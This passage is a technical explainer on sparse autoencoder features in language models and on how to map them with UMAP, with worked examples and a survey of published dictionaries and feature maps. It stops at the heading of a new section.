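# Feature steering and UMAP maps of the features learned by a language model

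## What a learned feature is

A learned feature is a direction in a language model's internal activity that tends to be active when some concept is present in the text. The concept may be as narrow as the Golden Gate Bridge or as broad as a mistake in computer code. Researchers obtain features by training a much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the internal numbers the language model produces as it reads. One sparse autoencoder can yield millions of features, too many to read through as a list, so researchers commonly use an algorithm called UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) to draw them as points on a plane, where related concepts tend to lie together. Researchers also commonly use feature steering, which holds a chosen feature at a set value while the model runs, to see how the model's behaviour changes.

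### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a mid-sized open model such as Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through a stack of 32 layers. Each layer uses the current vector to compute a new one, then adds the two together. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately, and it contains the units people usually call "neurons". After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

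This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer only adds to it, so its value halfway through the model is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They expected to find abstract concepts at that depth. The residual stream is also smaller than the MLP layer, so the work took less compute, and it already combines the parts of a concept that different earlier layers contribute. It still lacks any parts that later layers add, which Templeton and colleagues regard as a fundamental difficulty.

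### Why single neurons seemed the wrong unit

An individual neuron doesn't always represent a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We can infer little about a model's reasoning from the fact that such a neuron is active.

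The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or combination of neurons. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Nearly right angles are good enough when few concepts are present at once, because the small overlaps between directions then rarely add up enough to confuse one concept with another. If the hypothesis holds, a good description of the network's activity needs more directions than there are neurons, and only a few of them should be active on any one token.

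Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model whose neurons each respond to a single concept, but gave up because a neuron that responds to several concepts can give a lower loss. For example, a model might have a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model is right a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that mixes the two concepts.

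Features also differ from neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features with every neuron in all earlier layers, and for 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also used Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, as an automatic judge, and it explained 100 random features better than 100 random neurons. Researchers have since disagreed about whether neurons are already clean enough units.

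### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the residual stream vector x at one token, turns it into a long list of feature activations that are mostly zero, and rebuilds x from that list. The encoder computes the activation of feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, as long as x, that belongs to feature i. The encoder multiplies it with x entry by entry, sums the products and adds the constant aᵢ. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a negative aᵢ works as a threshold below which the feature stays off. The decoder then computes the rebuilt vector x̂:

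x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that the feature adds to the rebuilt activity, and b is a constant vector. All the weights start out more or less arbitrary, and training adjusts them to make the following loss small on average over a great many tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the true activity and the rebuilt activity. In the sum after it, the L1 penalty, each active feature adds an amount proportional to its activation, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening all the directions, without changing the rebuilt vector.

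The loss has no term for concepts. The resulting features are often readable, but this is an empirical finding, and Templeton and colleagues concede that the loss is only a proxy for the readability they wanted.

A toy case shows the parts at work. Suppose the residual stream had three numbers per token, and at some token x = (4.6, 4.0, 2.5). Two features are active: "bridges", with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation 5, and "San Francisco", with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and activation 2. With b set to zero, the decoder gives

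5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 5.2, 1.6)

The remainder is (1.6, −1.2, 0.9), with a squared length of 4.81. Both directions have length 1, so the penalty is λ × (5 + 2) = 7λ. The remainder is at right angles to both directions, so changing the two activations cannot reduce it. Only a third feature could, which would add to the penalty.

Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. For "bridges" and "San Francisco" it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48. In the real dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues found that features with a high cosine similarity tend to have related meanings, and feature maps rely on this.

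### Where the labels come from

A trained feature is identified by a number. To label it, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains this procedure for beginners. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) call describing a feature by the inputs that activate it the encoder view, and contrast it with the decoder view, which looks at the geometry of the decoder directions. A map positions features using the decoder but labels them using the encoder, so a feature's position and label need not agree.

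A feature's label can be tested by checking whether it helps a language model recognize the texts that activate the feature. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) had a language model write an explanation of a feature, then gave the model that explanation with a shuffled set of texts and asked it to pick out the ones that activate the feature. The model did somewhat better on features that are active less often.

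A feature's label best describes its strongest activations. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet were essentially all on references to the bridge, including the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles in several other languages. The feature was also weakly active on other bridges and tourist sights. A feature for transport infrastructure was weakly active on assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to determine the reverse, how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present, and left that question open.

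### The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The whole set of features from one sparse autoencoder is called its dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the same layer and called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Alive (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
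| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which is less than one in 100,000 of the largest dictionary's features. Dead features have decoder directions too, but no texts activate them, so nobody can label them. They also make a dictionary's total size a misleading measure of how many features work. Going from 4M to 34M features made the dictionary about eight times larger but gave it only a little over four times as many working features.

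The more living features a dictionary has, the rarer a concept can be and still get its own feature. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept whose frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of living features. By that rule, a dictionary needs about a billion living features to have an even chance of containing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

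### What the unexplained remainder means

The rebuilt activity explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer. A simple form of this measure, which He and colleagues use, is 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖². In the toy case, it is 1 − 4.81/43.41, or 89%. Other groups compare the error with the error from always guessing the average activity.

Some of the remainder is concepts the dictionary has no feature for. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the 34M dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, and that finding them all with the methods of the time would probably take more computing power than training the model had. So a concept's absence from a dictionary is poor evidence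 that the model lacks it. The concept may still be represented by a combination of features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

Another part is an artefact of the L1 penalty. If the toy case had a third feature pointing exactly along the remainder, an activation of 2.2 would rebuild x perfectly. But with λ = 1 the loss would be lowest at 1.7, because raising the activation further would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error. This systematic underestimate of how strongly features are present is called shrinkage, and later designs avoid it by dropping the L1 penalty. TopK autoencoders keep the K largest activations and set the rest to zero, while JumpReLU autoencoders set to zero any activation below a threshold learned for each feature. There may also be structure in the activity that no sum of single directions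 captures well, a possibility that Templeton and colleagues took seriously.

A high percentage of variance explained can hide large errors. In many models, a few tokens carry enormous values, known as massive activations, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction accurately scores well even if it reconstructs the others poorly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the reported error understates the error outside it by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), here roughly 890. A good score is also little evidence that the dictionary is the only one possible. In earlier work that Delisle and Tan cite, two training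 runs on the same model and data shared just 30% of their features.

### Dictionaries open to the public in 2026

Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on it. They can work with open models instead, and several groups have published dictionaries for these.

| Suite | Language models | Features per dictionary | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (August 2024) | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, part of 27B | 16K to 1M | Residual stream, attention, MLP |
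| Llama Scope (October 2024) | Llama-3.1-8B | 32K, 128K | Residual stream, attention, MLP |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 16K, 256K; also 64K, 1M at four layers | Residual stream, attention, MLP |
| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 32K to 128K | Residual stream only |

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and selected layers of the largest. Its range of sizes in the table comes from a comparison by He and colleagues. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall and colleagues) has largely superseded it. The newer suite provides residual stream dictionaries in four sizes at four depths in each Gemma 3 model, so it is the natural choice for studying how a concept changes as the dictionary grows. Its 1M dictionaries are about as large as the smallest of the three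 for Claude 3 Sonnet, and no suite in the table has larger ones.

A dictionary can come from the base model, which only continues text, or from the instruction-tuned version, which answers users, and the difference matters for steering a chatbot. Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries for both. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of its seven models, with 50 or 100 features active per token and hardly any dead features, but it uses the instruction-tuned version only for Qwen3.5-27B. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly fills this gap with dictionaries for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. For the newer Gemma 4 family, Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* provides a dictionary of 131K features from layer 30 of the 31B model. Anyone can browse it on the website Neuronpedia.

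The reconstruction scores of these suites are not directly comparable. Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the dominant direction was typically 2% to 5% higher than the total error for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, but about twice the total for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen-Scope it was nearly 100 times the total, but the gap shrank to about 3% when they removed the most extreme activations (about 0.8% of them), the kind that the Qwen Team had also left out of training.

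## How to draw a map of features with UMAP

To draw a feature map, UMAP first links each feature to the few features whose decoder directions are closest to its own, and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1. It then places all the features on a plane and moves them until linked features are close together and unlinked features are further apart. The layout depends only on the links, so it doesn't use the original distance between two unlinked features.

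*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) derives the algorithm from topology, assuming that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface (a manifold) inside the high-dimensional space. *On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) says the assumption of even spread is hard to defend for many of the datasets on which UMAP does well. The paper's analysis, described below, suggests that the assumption has little effect on the map.

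### Linking the features

Maps of decoder directions usually rely on cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a smaller value means closer directions. In the earlier toy case, the distance between "bridges" and "San Francisco" is 0.52. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, two random directions almost always have a cosine distance between 0.95 and 1.05, so two directions with a distance of 0.52 would be very close.

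UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours of each feature. Checking every pair would take about 134 million comparisons for a dictionary of 16,384 features, and about 72 trillion for the 12 million living features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. The software therefore uses an approximate search, whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of points. It also counts each feature as its own first neighbour, as Damrich and Hamprecht note, so setting k to 15 links each feature to 14 others.

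The link from feature i to its neighbour j gets the weight

w(i→j) = exp(−(d(i,j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where d(i,j) is the distance between them and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The local scale σᵢ sets how fast the weights fall off. UMAP chooses it separately for each feature, so that the k weights sum to log₂ k, a target that McInnes and colleagues settled on by experiment.

Suppose a feature has four neighbours at distances 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Then ρ is 0.2 and the weights must sum to log₂ 4 = 2. They sum to 1.42 with σ = 0.1 and to 2.61 with σ = 0.5, so the right σ lies between them. The algorithm keeps halving this interval until it finds that σ is about 0.24.

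| Neighbour | Distance d | d − ρ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 4th | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, even if the feature has no close match and its nearest neighbour is at a distance of 0.9. If all four distances in the example were twice as large, σ would also double and the weights would stay the same. The graph therefore contains almost no information about whether a feature comes from a crowded or a sparse part of the dictionary.

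Each pair of features can have two weights, one in each direction, which usually differ because each feature has its own ρ and σ. Suppose the second neighbour is in a more crowded area, with its own nearest neighbour at 0.07 and a local scale of 0.1. Its weight back to our feature is then exp(−0.23/0.1), or about 0.10. UMAP combines two weights a and b with the formula a + b − ab, which here gives 0.66 + 0.10 − 0.066, or about 0.69. If the weights were the probabilities of two independent events, this would be the probability that at least one of them happens. Two features are therefore linked even if only one of them is among the other's nearest neighbours.

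### Placing the features on the plane

To compare the layout with the graph, UMAP converts each distance s on the plane into a similarity between 0 and 1. Ideally the similarity would be 1 up to a chosen minimum distance and then decay exponentially. That function has a corner, which is awkward for an algorithm that follows slopes, so UMAP fits a smooth curve to it:

q(s) = 1 / (1 + A s²ᴮ)

*The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (Islam and Fleischer, 2025) gives the default values of A and B as about 1.58 and 0.89. With these values, two features have a similarity of 0.97 when they are 0.1 apart on the plane, 0.39 at a distance of 1, and 0.16 at a distance of 2.

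The published goal is to make these similarities match the joined weights, by minimising the cross-entropy over all pairs:

C = −Σ [w log q + (1 − w) log(1 − q)]

The first term is large when linked features lie far apart, and the second is large when unlinked features lie close together. For a single pair, the sum is smallest when q equals w. A pair with the weight 0.69 from the example would ideally end up about 0.49 apart.

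Nearly all pairs of features have no link, so computing the second term in full would be slow, and UMAP uses sampling instead. In each pass, it picks links with a probability equal to their weight and pulls the two ends of each one together. After every pull, it draws a few random features, called negative samples (five by default), and pushes one end of the link away from them. It treats all of them as non-neighbours, which is correct for most.

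The steps shrink to zero over the run. Islam and Fleischer found that this is necessary because a pull moves both points in a linked pair, and if it is too strong, they pass each other and end up further apart than they began. At full step size, this happens to any linked pair closer than about 1.07. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, constant steps blurred the clusters and left neighbours an average of 1.71 apart, compared with 0.56 for shrinking steps.

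### What UMAP optimises in practice

The sampling also changes the goal. In the published formula, the push between two unlinked features has a weight of 1. With only a few random features drawn after each pull, any particular pair is pushed far less often. Damrich and Hamprecht calculated the effective weight of the push as

r = (Dᵢ + Dⱼ) m / 2n

where Dᵢ is the sum of feature i's joined weights, m is the number of negative samples per pull and n is the number of points. For a dataset of worm cells, the intended weight averaged 0.9999 and the largest effective weight was 0.0043. The best similarity for a linked pair is then no longer w but w / (w + r).

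For a map of 16,384 features with 15 neighbours and five negative samples, r is about 0.0012. A link with weight 0.69 then has a target similarity of 0.998, and a link with weight 0.05 has a target of 0.977. The two pairs would ideally lie 0.49 and 4 units apart under the published formula, but 0.02 and 0.09 units apart under the effective one. The weights from the worked example therefore matter much less than whether a link exists.

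Damrich and Hamprecht tested this by inverting the weights, so that the furthest of a cell's neighbours had the strongest link. The map looked much the same, if anything slightly better. For feature maps, this means that the distance measure and the number of neighbours, which determine which features are linked, deserve more care than the exact weights. The strong pull also makes UMAP draw thin strands. Given a ring of points that was already two-dimensional, UMAP squeezed it almost into a line.

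In *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph*, Yang (2026) related UMAP to spectral clustering, an older method that places points to minimise the sum, over all links, of the weight times the squared distance. Yang proved that UMAP's pull is exactly this sum if a Gaussian curve replaces q, and approximately this sum for the default curve when linked points are close. The push has a different formula from the corresponding constraint in spectral clustering, but Yang argues that both serve to keep the points from collapsing onto one spot.

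The equivalence is most useful for explaining the starting layout. By default, UMAP starts from the exact solution of a spectral clustering problem on the same graph, and the pulls and pushes then rearrange it locally. Yang infers that more passes move the map further from that solution, improving local detail but making the broad arrangement less faithful.

### Which vectors to embed

**Decoder directions** are the usual choice, and the natural one for steering, because they are what features add to the model's activity. Neighbouring features on such a map should have similar effects on the model. Bricken and colleagues suggested that related features have similar directions because they have similar effects. For example, features that are active on full stops in different contexts should all raise the probability of a space and a capital letter. Dictionaries of different sizes can share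 a map, which makes feature splitting visible, but only if they come from the same layer of the same model, since directions from different models belong to different spaces.

**Encoder weights** determine when a feature is active. Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, that had very similar decoder directions. Their encoder weights were also similar, but less so, which helps the autoencoder tell the three cases apart. A map of encoder weights would therefore tend to spread out families of features that a decoder map places close together. It is useful for studying detection, such as which features might be confused with each other.

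**Co-activation** compares features by the tokens on which they are active. For each pair of features, Bricken and colleagues took the tokens on which the first was active and computed the cosine similarity between the two features' activations on those tokens. They repeated this for the tokens on which the second was active, kept the higher value and linked the features if it exceeded about 0.4. This method requires running a lot of text through the model, especially for rare features, but it can also compare features from different models if both are run on the same text.

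A fourth option is to embed the labels. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) used GPT-5-mini to describe 36,864 features of the small model SmolLM2, turned the descriptions into vectors with a text-embedding model, and mapped the vectors. Such a map is easy to browse, but its topic clusters are not evidence about the language model, because the method places features with similar labels together. Labelling errors also move the points. The prompt marked each active token with double angle brackets, and several descriptions mention these brackets, so some features may lie together because of the prompt's formatting. Labels don't affect the layout of a decoder map, so a cluster of features with related labels there is evidence about the model.

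### Distance, neighbours and spacing

Cosine distance ignores the length of a vector. This suits decoder directions, because doubling a direction's length and halving the feature's activation leaves the feature's contribution unchanged. Euclidean (straight-line) distance gives the same neighbours if all the vectors are scaled to length 1, since its square is then twice the cosine distance. Without that scaling, a long vector can look isolated merely because it is long. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows many features for special formatting tokens away from the main mass. One of Goodfire's two possible explanations is that these features have a large magnitude, which could only separate them if the distance measure took length into account.

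The number of neighbours sets the scale of the structure that the map can show. McInnes and colleagues found that small values preserve fine detail but tend to break the graph into many separate pieces, and can make random noise look like structure. Large values show the broad arrangement but average away the detail. Bricken and colleagues used 15 neighbours for a joint map of two dictionaries with 4,608 features in all. In a larger dictionary, 15 may be too few. If a concept has split into 40 features, the 15 neighbours of each, which include the feature itself, may all be among those 40, and the 40 can then form a separate cluster with no links to related concepts. It helps to raise the number with the size of the dictionary, or to draw the map at two or three values.

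The minimum distance controls how tightly UMAP can pack points. Low values give dense clumps, while higher values make individual points easier to tell apart. McInnes and colleagues regard the setting as essentially an aesthetic choice. Bricken and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 to 0.01 when they added a third dictionary, with 16,384 features, to the map.

### Starting layout and random seed

The spectral start is the better default because pulls and pushes act locally and have trouble fixing a poor overall arrangement. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) lists the starting layout among the strongest known influences on a map's global structure. The spectral start is less reliable when the graph has separate pieces, because there are no links between them to determine their relative positions.

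Two runs differ even with the same starting layout, because both the neighbour search and the sampling involve chance. Fixing the random seed makes a map repeatable but no more accurate than maps from other seeds. One of the tests in a later section compares maps from several seeds.

### Which features to leave out

Dead features should be removed before UMAP computes nearest neighbours. Otherwise they would take up places in the neighbour lists of live features, even if their points were later hidden.

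Bricken and colleagues found a less obvious cluster of features that were active on roughly one token in ten million. Almost none of them were interpretable, and they appeared to be a by-product of training the autoencoder. In large dictionaries, frequency alone does not always separate them from real but rare features, but they could be separated by also using the feature's constant in the encoder and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors.

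There is a stronger case for dropping features that are active on nearly every token from a co-activation map than from a decoder map. On a co-activation map, they are active alongside almost every other feature and can pull unrelated topics close together. On a decoder map, they do little harm because each is a single point, which can be marked in a different colour.

Some features are missing from a map for reasons unrelated to geometry. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features for Llama 3.3 70B and about 30% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, including both dead features and those it considered harmful. A reader who didn't know this might assume that features missing from the map are also missing from the dictionary.

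### One stage or two

UMAP can reduce the vectors to an intermediate number of dimensions before reducing them to the two dimensions of the map. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) used four dimensions for the intermediate step. The features came from InceptionV1, an image classifier, and were found by a relative of the sparse autoencoder trained on 32 rotated and mirrored versions of each image. Gorton measured the similarity of two features as their highest cosine similarity under any of the 32 transformations, so that detectors for the same curve at different angles counted as close. The map showed clear families of features, such as those for curves, lines and corners.

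It is hard to tell how much the extra stage contributed. Gorton says it best preserves the high-dimensional structure, but shows no one-stage map for comparison. An ordinary sparse autoencoder put through the same two stages gave blurrier families, but this is evidence for the new training method and similarity measure, not for the extra stage. Gorton's use of cosine distance in the second stage is also a technical problem. The first stage depends only on the distances between points, so its whole output could be shifted sideways and fit equally well. But the shift would change the angles measured from the origin, which would change the second map. Euclidean distance avoids this problem.

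One stage is simpler, and each further stage can add its own distortions. A better reason to use several stages is that they make maps of very large dictionaries easier to read. Marcílio-Jr and Eler used HUMAP, a hierarchical version of UMAP that takes random walks along the links and keeps the most visited features as landmarks. It maps the landmarks first, and a user can then select one to map the features around it. Selecting one landmark showed 20 features, including groups for programming symbols and list separators.

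### Finding and naming clusters

Clusters that people pick out by eye depend on accidents of the two-dimensional layout. Bricken and colleagues avoided this by making a separate ten-dimensional UMAP of the same decoder directions and clustering it with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves the remaining points unassigned. They allowed groups as small as three features and used the two-dimensional map only for display. They used a third, one-dimensional UMAP to order the list of clusters and unassigned features so that related entries appeared near each other.

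Hussein and colleagues coloured a map of 16,384 Gemma Scope features by cluster. They used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups until the desired number remains, and a language model then named the clusters. The labels of individual features usually come from a language model too, so the cluster names are two steps removed from the texts that activate the features. To check a name, it helps to read a random sample of the cluster's features, including some at its edge, and the texts that activate them.

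When researchers already have a list of topics, they can colour features by topic directly. Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied models that detect suicidal thoughts in online posts. They calculated each feature's average activation on posts about each risk factor, such as family issues or financial crisis, and assigned the feature to the topic with the highest average. This rule assigns a topic even to a feature that responds about equally to all of them, so it is also worth showing the gap between the two highest averages. The researchers used the map only for exploration, and used cosine distances in the original space to measure how well the models separated topics.

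### PCA and t-SNE

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the vectors onto the directions along which they vary most. It gives the same result every time and its axes have a definite meaning, but two axes are far too few for a dictionary. If the variance were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, two axes would capture 0.05% of it. t-SNE, the standard method before UMAP, is much more similar to UMAP. Damrich and colleagues showed that the two differ mainly in the loss, and that changing a single constant turns one kind of map into the other, with higher values giving tighter clusters. For 16,384 points the constant is about 27 million for UMAP and roughly 0.8 to 1.6 million for t-SNE, and the gap widens as the dictionary grows. UMAP's reputation for preserving the broad arrangement of the points better may be largely due to its spectral initialization, since t-SNE also preserves more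 of that arrangement when it starts from a similar layout. UMAP has a clearer advantage in speed. In tests by McInnes and colleagues on 200,000 word vectors, it took 6 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for a fast version of t-SNE and 4.7 hours for a standard one. PCA is useful for a first look, and a t-SNE map of the same features shows which clusters depend on UMAP's stronger attraction between points.

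### What to report with a map

Without its settings, nobody can redraw a map or judge how far its shape depends on them. The minimum is:

- the model, layer and dictionary, and whether the points are decoder directions, encoder weights, co-activations or labels
- which features are missing, how many, and why
- the distance measure, and whether the vectors had length 1
- the number of neighbours and the minimum distance
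- the starting layout, random seed, number of passes and negative samples
- any intermediate dimensions, with the distance measure for each stage
- the clustering algorithm, its settings and the space in which it ran
- who or what named the clusters, and from which texts or labels
- the version of the UMAP software

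## What feature maps have shown

In published maps, features with related labels tend to lie near each other. The maps also show how a concept splits into more features as the dictionary grows, and which topics account for most of the dictionary's features.

| Language model | Year of map | Features |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | 2023 | 4,608 from two dictionaries; 20,992 from three |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | Neighbourhoods from the 1M, 4M and 34M dictionaries |
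| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | Not stated |
| Gemma 2, size not stated | 2025 | 16,384 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2025 | Selected from about 65,000 in each of 26 layers |
| SmolLM2 | 2026 | 36,864 |
| Two ALBERT classifiers | 2026 | 4,096 each |

### The one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues placed 4,096 features from one dictionary and 512 from a smaller one on the same plane. Both dictionaries came from the MLP layer of a one-layer model with 512 neurons. A second map added a dictionary of 16,384 features. On that map, features for Arabic script, base64 and many other specific contexts formed tight clusters.

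The base64 cluster had more features in larger dictionaries. The smallest dictionary had one base64 feature, which seemed to be active on every token of a base64 string. The middle one had three. One responded more to letters and another to digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. The researchers decoded the strings that activated the third feature most and found ordinary text, which they did not find in the top strings for the other two. One token that strongly activated it decodes to six spaces.

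Nobody had set out to look for that distinction. A user can look for others in any joint map by finding a cluster where a small dictionary has one feature and a larger one has several, then reading the texts that activate each one to learn how the features differ.

### Neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

With millions of features, it is more practical to start from one feature and look at those near it. Templeton and colleagues did this for several features, using cosine similarity to find their neighbours in all three dictionaries.

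Features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, are close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County are somewhat further away. Features for tourist regions elsewhere, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are even further away and share only a type of place with the bridge.

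The neighbourhood of an immunology feature has several distinct clusters. One covers people with weakened immune systems. In one direction, it leads to specific diseases such as colds and flu, then immune responses, then the organs involved. In another, it leads to microscopic parts of the immune system, such as antibodies, and then techniques such as vaccination. Legal and social immunity form a cluster well apart from the medical ones. The dictionary therefore separates the two senses of the word, but they are still in the same neighbourhood. The map does not show whether this is because of the shared word or the shared idea of protection.

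Different regions of the map around "inner conflict" have different themes. Features for balancing trade-offs lie near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, while features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are farther away. These regions are not cleanly separated, so a clustering algorithm would have to draw boundaries that the data barely support.

These neighbourhoods help users find related concepts they would not have thought to search for, including candidates for steering. However, these examples are hand-picked, and showing how much of such structure is real requires statistical tests.

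### Feature splitting

A "San Francisco" feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4M dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary. This is feature splitting, in which several more specific features replace a broad one. The number of living features grew about twelvefold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, so San Francisco's share of them stayed roughly the same.

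Larger dictionaries also cover new concepts. In the same neighbourhood, the 4M and 34M dictionaries have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the 1M dictionary, whose nearest features do not seem related. On a joint map, a user can often tell whether a cluster of new features covers a new concept by checking whether it contains a related feature from the smaller dictionary.

Dorrell (2026) argues in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the training loss favours splitting even when the model has a general concept of San Francisco, so splitting does not show that the model lacks one. Suppose a model represents "San Francisco" and "restaurants in San Francisco" as two directions at right angles, and both are present with strength 1. Two features, one for each direction, would incur an L1 penalty of 2λ. One feature pointing halfway between the directions would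 reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

Representing San Francisco and a detail, such as a hotel or a park, with one combined feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two separate features. If every mention of the city comes with a detail like this, the broad San Francisco feature is no longer needed and disappears. The combined features all contain the San Francisco direction, so any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if the city and detail directions are equal in length and at right angles to each other. This would explain why features produced by a split lie close together on a map.

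If a concept is sometimes mentioned without any detail, the broad feature for it remains but stays off whenever a narrower feature activates instead. Researchers call this absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for numbers that stops responding to dates and percentages once these have their own features. The broad feature's label can then look right even though the feature misses many of the cases the label describes.

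Feature splitting may continue however large the dictionary gets. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. In Dorrell's analysis, a wide enough dictionary keeps splitting features until every distinct direction in the data has its own. If so, a larger dictionary is not necessarily closer to the concepts the model uses. The analysis assumes an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder, so it applies less directly to TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

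*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) offers some evidence that feature splitting depends on the method. With two methods related to the sparse autoencoder, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. A third method, which breaks down the model's weights instead of its activity, used 6,500 to 7,000 components however many were available. But the growth with the first two methods could come from new concepts as well as from splitting, and counting features cannot distinguish between them.

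Small dictionaries can introduce a distortion of their own by merging concepts that often occur together into one feature, an effect that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls "hedging". A small dictionary is still a sensible starting point for an overview, and a larger one can then show whether a broad feature combines several concepts.

Bricken and colleagues found that features for technical writing could merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next, so tracing them doesn't always produce a tree. Narrower features also had different effects from broader ones. A feature for "the" in mathematical text raised the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier".

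Whether two features count as similar also depends on the measure. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two features can have identical decoder directions but never be active together, or be active in perfect proportion but have decoder directions at right angles. In their idealised model of a split, the narrow features keep the broad feature's direction but divide its activity between them. If eleven features divide it equally, each has an activation similarity to the broad feature of √(1/11), or about 0.30, although its decoder similarity is 1.

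A simple co-activation map with a threshold of 0.4 would miss all eleven links. The measure Bricken and colleagues used avoids this because, in the idealised case, the similarity is 1 on the tokens where the narrow feature is active.

### Which concepts get a feature

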